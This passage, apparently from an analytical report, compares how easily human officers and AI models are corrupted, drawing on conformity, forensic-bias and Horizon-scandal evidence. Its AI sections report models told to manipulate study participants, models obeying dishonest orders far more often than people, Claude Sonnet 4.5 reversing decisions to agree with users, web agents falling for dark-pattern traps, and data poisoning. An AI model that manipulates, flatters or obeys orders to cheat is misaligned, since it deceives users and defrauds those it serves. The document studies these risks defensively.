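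The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their identifications and exclusions. The table shows how that rate varied with the examiners' own difficulty ratings, and how often a different examiner reached the same decision.

| Original decision | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification, difficult | 69% | 55% |
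| Exclusion, easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, difficult | 70% | 50% |

The examiners rarely reversed a conclusion outright. Of 265 correct identifications, 20 changed to no conclusion and 9 to exclusions, and none of 470 correct exclusions changed to an identification. The examiners mostly wavered over whether they had seen enough to decide, which is less alarming than switching between match and mismatch on the same prints.

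Some inconsistency is useful, because a second examination can catch a mistake that a fixed program would repeat every time. When Ulery and colleagues showed examiners 226 pairs that the examiners had wrongly excluded the first time, the examiners repeated the mistake in only 30 per cent of cases. The researchers estimated that a different examiner would have repeated it in 19 per cent.

But inconsistency also makes a corrupt examiner harder to catch. Honest examiners failed to repeat about three in ten of their difficult identifications, so an examiner who took a bribe to downgrade a match to "cannot tell" would be doing something that colleagues also do without a bribe. An auditor would need to see a pattern over many cases.

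### Keeping an answer under pressure

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer aloud. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that when they did, his 123 participants answered wrongly 36.8 per cent of the time.

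Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern with 202 students. Each student sat with five confederates and answered fifth, and the confederates gave wrong answers on six of ten lines. About half the students received a flat fee, and they were wrong on 33 per cent of those six lines. The others earned an extra Swiss franc for every correct answer, and they were wrong on 25 per cent. Hardly anyone made a mistake when the group was right.

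The confederates also answered five political questions aloud. When they agreed that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of students agreed too, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates disagreed. Across the five questions, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. The questions were broad, though, and many students may never have thought about them.

Other replications have given lower figures. Franzen and Mader cite an analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent. In Britain in 1980, Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer tested students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry and got one conforming answer in 396. Earlier experiments on payment also had inconsistent results. In one, a reward for accuracy made people conform more when the task was hard.

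*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects to the way textbooks present Asch's results. About 68 per cent of answers under pressure were independent, and some participants never conformed, although roughly three-quarters conformed at least once. The three-quarters figure matters more when an attacker needs only one wrong approval from any of several officers.

Asch's experiment also measured what people said in front of others. Some participants told him afterwards that they had known the group was wrong, and people conformed much less when they wrote their answers privately. A payments officer who voices agreement in a meeting may still hold the right view and act on it later.

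Pressure can also come from background information. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five experienced fingerprint examiners who had each declared a match in a real case in 2000. About five years later, a colleague gave each examiner the prints from their own case again, but described them as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The examiners had agreed months earlier to be tested at some unknown time, so they took this for ordinary work. Their instructions were to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

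One examiner still called the prints a match, three now called them a definite mismatch, and one decided there was too little information to tell.

The experiment tested only five people, four of whom changed their minds, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. It also had no comparison group who saw their old prints without the misleading story, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Ulery and colleagues' results suggest that spontaneous changes are unlikely to explain the whole finding. Even if all five comparisons were difficult, each with a 31 per cent chance of a spontaneous change, four or more changes would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Only 9 of the 265 correct identifications in Ulery and colleagues' study became exclusions, compared with three of the five in this experiment.

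Weaker context has had smaller effects. In a follow-up, six examiners reviewed old cases, some of which came with ordinary case information such as news of a confession, and changed six of 48 earlier decisions. In 2008 Lisa Hall and Emma Player gave 70 British fingerprint experts the same mark, presented as evidence in either a murder or a forgery. Many of those given the murder case felt that it had affected them, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ significantly.

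A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. So the effect is probably real, but the rate of four in five is a poor guide to everyday casework.

### Keeping an answer when the record is false

A false record can give people a reason to change their minds without anyone pressuring them, and it can even mislead them about their own choices. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face in front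 of them, sometimes citing features that the face they had chosen did not have.

The researchers called this choice blindness. A preference between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, so Hall and Johansson later tested moral opinions. They asked 160 people to mark on a form how far they agreed with a set of statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants read the form back minutes later, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it fluently.

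A misleading question can also sway people's memory of an event. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 195 students slides of a car accident that included either a stop sign or a yield sign. A later question mentioned one of the signs in passing. When the question mentioned the sign they had seen, 75 per cent of students later picked the correct slide, compared with 41 per cent when it mentioned the other sign.

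Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory in this misinformation effect. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out in 1985 that some students may never have noticed the sign and used the question to fill the gap. They ran similar experiments in which the final test offered the original item and a new one, but not the item falsely suggested. Misled participants did about as well as the others, so the suggestion had probably not erased what they remembered. The distinction may not matter to a forger, because a witness who reports the false detail does the same damage either way.

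False information can also spread from one piece of evidence to another. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes experiments in which eyewitnesses often changed their line-up choice after hearing that a suspect had confessed. In another experiment, people who had truthfully supported an innocent suspect's alibi stopped doing so when they learned of a confession. A court might then count the confession, the identification and the missing alibi as three separate reasons to convict, although the last two depended on the first.

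### When the record comes from a computer

People may trust a record more because a machine produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, and it can change what people see as well as what they decide.

Fingerprint examiners often start from a list of candidates that a program draws from a database and ranks by similarity. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, altered such lists for 23 examiners who believed they were doing normal casework. Each examiner worked through 160 marks, with 10 or 20 candidate prints for each. Most lists did not contain the true match. In the others, the researchers placed it at or near the top or bottom.

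The true match's position in the program's list affected whether fingerprint examiners missed it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they declared a false match, they tended to choose a print from the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. Changing the program's similarity scores had no such effect. Someone who could reorder the list might therefore steer an examiner without altering any fingerprints.

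*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 149 members of the public. Participants compared a photograph of a robber with three similar-looking men, each shown beside a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the face with the top score 4.21 for similarity on average, and the face with the lowest score 3.20.

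Yet the scores did not affect whom participants accused. Of the 110 who picked someone, about a third chose the man with each score. Background information did more harm, because participants most often misidentified the man the researchers had randomly described as having committed similar crimes. They were untrained people doing an online task, and only 21 of them passed an attention check, so the results are weak evidence about professional examiners.

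### Why people often do not budge

Election campaigns find it hard to persuade voters, even though a few strangers in a room can move political opinions by 38 points. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in the United States, such as visits, phone calls and post. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Contact long before the vote sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded.

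Voters in a general election usually know which party they support, and many see that support as part of who they are. They also hear from the other side. The students in Bern had a few seconds to answer a question they may not have considered before, with five people watching. An officer's judgement about an unfamiliar supplier is probably closer to the students' answers. The campaigns also offered arguments, which a voter can reject, while a forged record contains what looks like a fact.

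Colleagues can protect people as well as mislead them. When Asch planted one ally who gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors as when the group was unanimous. An attacker who has fooled most of an office may still fail if one officer objects aloud, because others with private doubts then know they are not alone.

### When an AI system does the persuading

A language model can argue with thousands of people at once and adapt to what each of them writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, could change people's minds. The 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India gave a view on a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements, then either chatted with the model or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers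 told the model to use manipulative tactics in some chats, while in others they gave it only the hidden goal of persuading the participant and told it not to deceive.

The table covers participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards, and gives the share who switched.

| Subject | After cards | After a chat, goal only | After a chat, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
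| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

A switch meant crossing the middle of a 100-point scale, so a move from 45 to 55 counted. Actions changed less than opinions. After a manipulative chat about the funds, 62 per cent of participants risked bonus money on the strategy they had ended up with, compared with 52 per cent after the cards. In the policy test, the difference in donations was too small to distinguish from chance.

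The researchers had invented both the funds and the supplements, so participants could not check what the model said about either against anything they remembered. That therefore cannot fully explain why the effect was large for the funds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model dull and repetitive on health, and that the health cards, written as user reviews, were unusually convincing.

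Manipulation added little outside the health test. In the policy chats, another AI model detected manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of responses when Gemini was told to use them and in 9 per cent when it was not, but nearly the same share of people changed their minds in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. Most of the effect seems to have come from fluent, one-sided argument, which is harder to guard against because it contains nothing obviously improper.

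Participants also rarely notice that they are being steered. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices against their interests. People could flag anything manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged nothing. Without help, participants followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. Well-timed warnings cut this to 53.7 per cent but did not increase flagging.

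When the warning also required a written response, compliance was 63.0 per cent, which was not a statistically clear improvement over no warning. Each version had only about 30 participants. No group received the same recommendations without the dark patterns, so part of the 71.7 per cent may reflect ordinary willingness to take advice.

Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions straight after the chat, so their results don't show how long the changes lasted. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, followed 120 people for a week after they had read a mixture of manipulative and neutral AI responses. After a week, responses that claimed expert authority scored 0.61 on a persistence index from 0 to 1, emotional ones 0.57 and neutral ones 0.32.

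These numbers deserve little weight. The researchers devised the index themselves, and neutral responses scored 0.32 on it, so it measures something besides manipulation. Every participant also saw several kinds of response, so it is hard to know which one caused a change a week later. Asif and colleagues also report both 0.71 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same correlation between the strength of the manipulation and its effect.

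In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported better evidence that a chat can have lasting effects. They found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction was still there two months later. The model was arguing for the truth, though, and a true belief may be easier to sustain because later evidence tends to support it.

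### The Post Office Horizon scandal

From 1999 the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. Faults in the software made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon.

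People believed Horizon's records at every stage. The Post Office's own investigator found no evidence that Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress in Hampshire, had stolen anything, but prosecutors still charged her with theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after they agreed to drop the theft charge in return. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. When the Post Office sued him, he argued that the computer was wrong. In 2007 the judge found it "inescapable" that Horizon had been working properly, and the legal costs bankrupted Castleton.

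English law made such conclusions more likely. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters had little access to the data that might have provided it.

In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which ran the system, could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A 2024 Act of Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions.

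Horizon was an accident rather than an attack, since it required no forgery. Honest trust in the computer was only part of the cause. The Post Office had its reputation and money to protect, and the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that it had failed to disclose evidence of Horizon's faults. But the judges and juries had no such interest, and many of them believed the figures too. A forger with the same remote access could have relied on that belief. Knowledge-base poisoning exploits a similar dependence by language models on the information they are given, and replacing the model with a person does not remove that dependence.

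### When a person notices

The subpostmasters often knew that something was wrong because they had evidence from outside the system: they remembered the day's business, and some kept receipts. Alan Bates, who later led the legal action, worked through his branch's records in Llandudno and traced much of an early shortfall to duplicated entries. But the system's records made suspects of the people who knew most, which gave investigators a reason to disbelieve them.

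They were also isolated. Many subpostmasters have testified that the Post Office told them nobody else was having problems with Horizon, which left them in much the same position as Asch's lone participant. Some began to doubt themselves or suspect their own staff. That changed as they found one another, particularly after the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009.

An officer in the payments office might catch a false register entry because they remember refusing the firm last month, have a paper file that shows no approval, or live near its supposed warehouse and know that the site is a car park. Suppose officers have such knowledge about 30 per cent of suppliers and speak up half the time when it conflicts with the register. They would then catch 15 per cent of false entries placed at random.

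A forger would not place them at random, though. No officer can remember a sham company that has never dealt with the office, though its owner may not have intended this. The paper file would still help, because it would contain no approval, but only if somebody opened it before paying.

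## What happens when people and machines face the same test

A fair comparison of people and machines requires giving both the same task and scoring them the same way. Asch's experiments and He's test with building regulations don't show which is harder to corrupt, because judging the length of a line in front of strangers has little in common with answering questions from a poisoned database. Researchers have made fair comparisons using dishonest orders and deceptive websites, and to some extent legal cases.

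### Orders to cheat

Suppose the manager of the payments office is the one who wants the sham company paid. The manager can tell the officer or the model to pass the invoice, without having to bribe or hack anyone. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to dishonest orders, using two games with small sums of money.

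In the first game, players all saw the same ten die rolls on a screen, reported them, and earned one cent per point reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, and ten sixes paid 60. The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to report the rolls, and to state which numbers they wanted reported. An instruction counted as fully dishonest if its writer wanted a six every time.

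Another 975 people acted as agents and carried out four instructions each. GPT-4 did the same job. For one randomly chosen instruction, the human agents earned five cents for every number that matched the writer's wishes, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Neither the people nor the model was told whether the writer had been addressing a person or a machine.

People carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a follow-up with more models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent.

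In the second game, players earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income. A 35 per cent tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Again, some people wrote instructions for 869 others and for the language models. When the writer wanted to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26 per cent of the time and machines 61 per cent.

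In the tax test, unlike the first, people were no more likely than machines to be honest. Both declared the full income 35 per cent of the time. People declared part of the income in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for machines, and machines more often declared none.

An officer can't compromise this way on an invoice, only approve it or not. If everyone who compromised in the tax game had instead refused an all-or-nothing order, machines would have been 35 percentage points more compliant than people, but there would have been no gap if everyone who compromised had obeyed.

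The low stakes also make it hard to apply the results to an office. A human agent who refused to cheat lost at most 50 cents in the die-roll game, whereas an officer who defies a manager may lose their job. Real officers might obey more often for that reason, but they risk prison if they help with a fraud, and nobody in the games faced punishment. The agents also could not report the person who gave the order, so the games did not measure one of the main protections that honest staff provide.

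When a manager or a briber can ask several officers in turn, refusals offer little protection unless they lead to reports. If three officers each have a 42 per cent chance of obeying, decide independently and do not report the request, the chance that at least one obeys is about 80 per cent.

### What a prohibition changes

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether any of three written warnings would make the models refuse. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third forbade it. They put each warning either in the operator's standing instructions, which the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's instructions.

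The flat prohibition worked best in both games when placed at the end of the user's instructions. In the die-roll game, this was the only one of the six combinations that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from mostly complying. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest with any of the six. In the tax game, the milder messages in the same position also worked well for every model except Llama.

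A manager who wants to cheat will not add a rule against it. The office could have its software add one automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to know in advance what to forbid. The rule "Never approve a supplier that is not in the register" would block one fraud, but the manager could still order another, such as paying a genuine supplier twice. A general appeal to integrity would cover both, but it was less effective in the experiments.

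All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 93 per cent figure may not apply to a model that an office would use now. Newer models may not refuse more often, since the oldest of the four was the easiest to restrain. An office can test its own model fairly cheaply by giving it a few hundred dishonest orders, but it could not test its staff this way without their noticing.

The experiments also suggest that a machine can make its users less honest if it takes orders in a way that lets them ask for cheating without saying so. When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When they instead had a machine report for them and set its goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

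This effect did not appear when people had to put their wishes into words. In the die-roll game, there was no clear evidence that writers asked for more cheating from a machine than from a person. In the tax game, they wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of their income on average and people to declare 85 per cent. A payments office would therefore do better to make managers write out what they want than give them a slider between "careful" and "fast".

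### Deceptive websites

Outsiders can also mislead a decision-maker through the design of a website. An employee or AI agent buying office supplies online may encounter dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to the order. Two studies gave people and agents the same shopping tasks and reached different conclusions.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) added dark patterns to 55 real websites as the pages loaded. It has 313 tasks, such as ordering a jacket in a given colour and size. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5 per cent of the dark patterns and the five agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most participants did not suspect that the researchers had added anything.

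*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found a wide gap between people and agents. The study tested 200 people and six agents on 600 tasks on AI-generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. The table shows the share of traps that worked in each study.

| | SusBench | DECEPTICON, generated sites | DECEPTICON, real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| Agents | 31.7–37.6% | 59.6–78.5% | 55.0–71.4% |

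The human results are almost the same in both studies, although one used young, well-educated volunteers on a university campus and the other recruited people online. Only the agent results differ. SusBench was small enough that it could have missed a gap of several percentage points between people and agents, but it would have detected a gap of 30 or 40 points.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different software to connect the models to the websites. DECEPTICON ran four of its six agents on a simple program that allowed at most 15 steps, whereas SusBench used a widely available browsing tool and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, because both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

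In an appendix to DECEPTICON, Cuvin and colleagues report a smaller test of the same OpenAI and Anthropic agents. The traps worked on them 41.7 and 46.6 per cent of the time, not far above the 36.3 and 37.6 per cent in SusBench. But the agents failed to complete many of the 60 tasks. SusBench left out runs in which the agent never responded to the trap, while DECEPTICON counted every run in which the trap was not triggered as the agent avoiding it.

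Correcting for failed runs could restore much of the gap. OpenAI's agent failed in 38.3 per cent of runs and Anthropic's in 27.6 per cent. If no trap worked in those runs, traps worked in about 68 and 64 per cent of the remaining runs, respectively. These are upper limits, because a trap may have worked in some of the failed runs.

SusBench and DECEPTICON also used different tasks. In SusBench, agents avoided about 93 per cent of the traps that used fake popularity, such as a claim that many other customers had signed up. In DECEPTICON, these traps worked on agents between 60 and 94 per cent of the time, but on people only 18 per cent.

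A likely reason is how much the instructions left open. A SusBench agent told to buy a particular jacket had no reason to accept a free trial, even if the website said it was popular. Some DECEPTICON tasks required a judgement, such as choosing "the best" air fryer, and a fake sign of popularity then looks like evidence. People may discount such claims because they have seen so many of them. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the instructions, but it suggests that an office should tell an agent exactly what to buy rather than ask it to find the best supplier.

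The gap is unlikely to come from traps tailored to agents. Cuvin and colleagues had a method for making each generated trap harder in later rounds, based on how an AI agent had handled it, but they ran only one round to avoid fitting the traps to the agent. Agents also did much worse than people on the real websites, where companies had designed the traps for human customers.

### Which traps work on whom

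People and agents in SusBench mostly failed on the same traps. The hardest was a fee that appeared only when someone clicked a line of text. People found it 18 per cent of the time and agents 8 to 15 per cent. Both also did poorly with boxes that were already ticked and with double negatives. Almost none of them fell for a large, bright button next to the small one they needed. Participants said they dismissed most pop-ups by reflex, which works against an obvious trap but not against one that takes careful reading to notice.

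Agents also had weaknesses that came from how they read a page. Two agents that worked only from screenshots safely closed 66 per cent of pop-up advertisements, compared with 86 per cent for people. Agents that also received the page's underlying code safely closed at least 93 per cent, probably because the code revealed the faint closing button. But on some pages the software that supplied this code separated a fake button from the word "Advertisement" above it, and two of the three agents using the software avoided fewer than half of the disguised advertisements. These differences were not statistically significant once Guo and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons, although recordings of the agents' actions support the explanations.

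Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. In their detailed results, the traps worked on the smallest 43.8 per cent of the time and on the largest 73.7 per cent, although the main text gives 38.5 per cent for the smallest.

Part of this increase may have come from the smallest model's incompetence. It completed only 11.7 per cent of its tasks, compared with 38.6 per cent for the largest, and an agent that gets lost on the first page never reaches a trap at the checkout. The traps worked almost four times per completed task on the smallest model and about twice on the largest. The pattern also did not hold across the leading models, where GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o.

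The evidence that longer reasoning can do harm is stronger. When the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the traps' success rate rose from 57.7 to 71.2 per cent. The share of tasks completed fell from 38.5 to 26.9 per cent, so greater competence cannot explain the increase. In one task, the model with the short limit dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" and closed it. With the long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought the air fryer. Another model, OpenAI's o3, showed almost no change with more reasoning.

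Warnings helped the agents, but not enough to match people. Describing the common traps in the instructions cut the traps' success rate by an average of 12 percentage points across four models. Telling the agent which kind of trap was on the page cut it by about 29 points. Even with that help, GPT-5 fell for 39.4 per cent of the traps on the generated sites, compared with 31.0 per cent for people who had received no warning. The second method also assumed a perfect trap detector, but when asked to identify the traps themselves, the models were right on only 32 to 71 per cent of the steps.

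### Persuasive advocates

An outsider with no access to the database or the model may still be able to argue a case. For example, a supplier that the payments office has turned down can appeal, and a well-written appeal might succeed where a clumsy one with the same facts would fail.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which the original judges had disagreed, because these leave the most room for persuasion. Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote short arguments for both sides. An AI judge then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. The researchers tested 20 judges, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning as two judges.

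Each advocate argued for either side at random. A judge that paid no attention to the quality of the arguments would therefore let each advocate win about half the time. For a given pair, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of cases that the two advocates won and $n$ is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the result is $(75-25)/200 = 0.25$. A score of 0 means that they won equally often, and 0.5 means that the same advocate always won.

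Across all pairs, the stronger advocate won an average of 58 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63 to more than 90 per cent.

The averages slightly exaggerate the effect. Two equally good advocates will seldom win the same number of cases, and the formula counts any difference as persuasion. With roughly 100 cases for each pair, a judge that tossed a coin would appear to favour one advocate about 54 per cent of the time. All 20 judges showed a statistically significant effect, but the 58 per cent at the bottom of the range is only about 4 percentage points above chance, rather than 8.

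No human judges took this test, so it can't show whether people are harder to sway. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, but they agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Like the AI judges, both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges evidently responded to something the graduates did not consider important.

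Judges are supposed to respond to better arguments, and these cases had no agreed answer, so a win for the better advocate does not show that anyone corrupted the judge. Some evidence suggests that legal content mattered as well as style. Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and gave one a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

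A judge that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, had the lowest average persuadability of the 20 judges. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, it reversed 58 per cent of its decisions. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversed 11 per cent. Even that rate would be a problem for an office, because the order of two documents in a file has nothing to do with which is right.

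Some models also changed their answer more often when an argument directly challenged a decision they had already made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided each case without hearing from either side. When it considered the case afresh with an argument for the side it had decided against, it reached the opposite conclusion 11 per cent of the time. When it also saw its first answer, and the argument came as the user's reply, it switched 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 switched less often when it saw its first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to a tendency to agree with users, which training for helpfulness can produce. A rejected supplier could benefit from replying to such a model, so an office could reduce the risk by starting a new session for each appeal.

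### Sympathetic defendants

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges by giving it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to the judges. The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it.

The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as did law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make the model behave more like the judges. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they even told it to consider sympathy, but it mentioned the sympathetic facts and then treated them as legally irrelevant.

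Someone trying to corrupt a decision can exploit sympathy. The owner of the sham company could tell the payments officer that forty families will go hungry if the invoice is paid late, and GPT-4o might be less likely to give in. But a judge's sympathy may also reflect experience. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article argues that the model cannot recognise, as an experienced judge can, when following precedent would be unjust, and its resemblance to the students fits that reading. A Washington Post passage reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* found the result just as compatible with human fallibility as with superior wisdom.

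Relying on precedent is also a weakness if someone can forge one. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that courts increasingly receive filings with legal citations made up by AI systems. A model that follows precedent closely might give such a citation more weight than a judge would, unless it could look the case up. Posner and Saran used only genuine differences in precedent, so their experiment did not test this.

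The human sample is also small. The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, about eight to a version, and all of them considered the same crime. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The experiment shows that a person and a machine can respond to different parts of the same file, but it is too limited to show that models in general are immune to sympathy. Suttle and Lillis's results on the order of arguments also show that a model can ignore one irrelevant detail and still respond to another.

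The table brings the direct comparisons together, along with the test that no human judges took.

| Task | People | Machines | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues: order to report a six every time | 42% obeyed | 93% obeyed (GPT-4) | Older models obeyed dishonest orders much more often than people did when little was at stake |
| Köbis and colleagues: order to declare no income | 26% obeyed; 39% declared part | 61% obeyed; 4% declared part | Both cheated equally often, but people cheated less fully |
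| Guo and colleagues: traps on real websites, exact instructions | Traps worked 32.5% of the time | 31.7–37.6% | No large difference on these tasks |
| Cuvin and colleagues: traps on generated and real websites | 31.0–33.4% | 55.0–78.5% | Agents were easier to mislead here; the software and the tasks may explain part of the gap |
| Suttle and Lillis: competing legal arguments | Not tested | Stronger advocate won 58–71% of cases on average | AI judges respond to the advocate; whether people do so less is unknown |
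| Posner and Saran: war crimes appeal | Sympathy mattered, precedent did not | Precedent mattered, sympathy did not (GPT-4o) | An attacker might need a different approach for each |

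## How far one compromise spreads

Tests that compare one person with one machine show how easily each can be corrupted, but an office also needs to know how many decisions that would affect. A bribed officer can approve only the invoices that reach their desk, while an altered model may handle every invoice the office receives.

### The cost of a changed decision

Suppose the owner of the sham company pays an officer $10,000 for 20 approvals, or $500 each. Altering the rule in the office's payment program would cost $200,000, mostly to hire a skilled intruder, but the rule affects 100,000 decisions, so the cost is $2 per decision. In this invented example, the attack on the program costs 20 times as much in total but only 1/250 as much per decision.

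The low price helps only an attacker who wants to change many decisions. If the sham company has just 20 invoices to submit, altering the rule costs $10,000 per approval, and bribery is cheaper for fewer than 400 invoices. A hostile government trying to disrupt a whole payment system could use all 100,000. The cost of corrupting a machine may also stay the same as its use grows. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would cost no more to write if a thousand offices used the model instead of one.

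Averages can hide the difference between corrupting one officer and corrupting one machine. Imagine 200 officers who each handle 500 invoices a year and each have a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt in any year. On average, corrupt officers will handle 5,000 of the 100,000 invoices. The average is the same for one machine that handles all 100,000 and has the same chance of being corrupt. But if the officers become corrupt independently of one another, the office will have about ten corrupt officers in a typical year and almost always at least one. With the machine, it will have no corrupt decisions in 19 years out of 20, and in the other year every payment will be in doubt. The Horizon scandal was closer to the machine case, since all the affected branches relied on one system.

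### The arithmetic of several checkers

An office can limit the damage by having three checkers vote on each invoice. The sham company then needs two of them. Assume that a corrupt checker always votes for the sham company, that an honest one always votes against it, and that each has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being corrupt, independently of the others. Exactly two can be corrupt in three ways, and all three in one way, so the risk is

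$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3(0.0025)(0.95) + 0.000125 = 0.00725$$

or about 1 in 138, compared with 1 in 20 for a single checker. If the three checkers are copies of one altered model, they are all corrupt or all honest, and the risk stays at 0.05.

Most real arrangements fall between the two. Suppose a fifth of each checker's risk comes from a shared cause that corrupts all three at once. That cause has a probability of 0.01. When it is absent, each checker still has a separate 0.04 chance of being corrupt. (The total for each checker is then 0.0496, close enough to 0.05.) The risk that at least two are corrupt is

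$$0.01 + 0.99\,[\,3(0.04)^2(0.96) + (0.04)^3\,] = 0.01 + 0.99(0.004672) \approx 0.0146$$

This is twice the risk with independent checkers, and the shared cause accounts for about two-thirds of it. Engineers call it common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Hiring more checkers does little to prevent it. With five checkers and a majority of three, the risk falls only to about 0.0106, and no number of checkers can bring it below 0.01.

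Even 0.0146 may be too low, because the calculation assumes that the shared cause of failure occurs by chance. An attacker who knows that all three checkers rely on one database will target that database.

### The two-person rule

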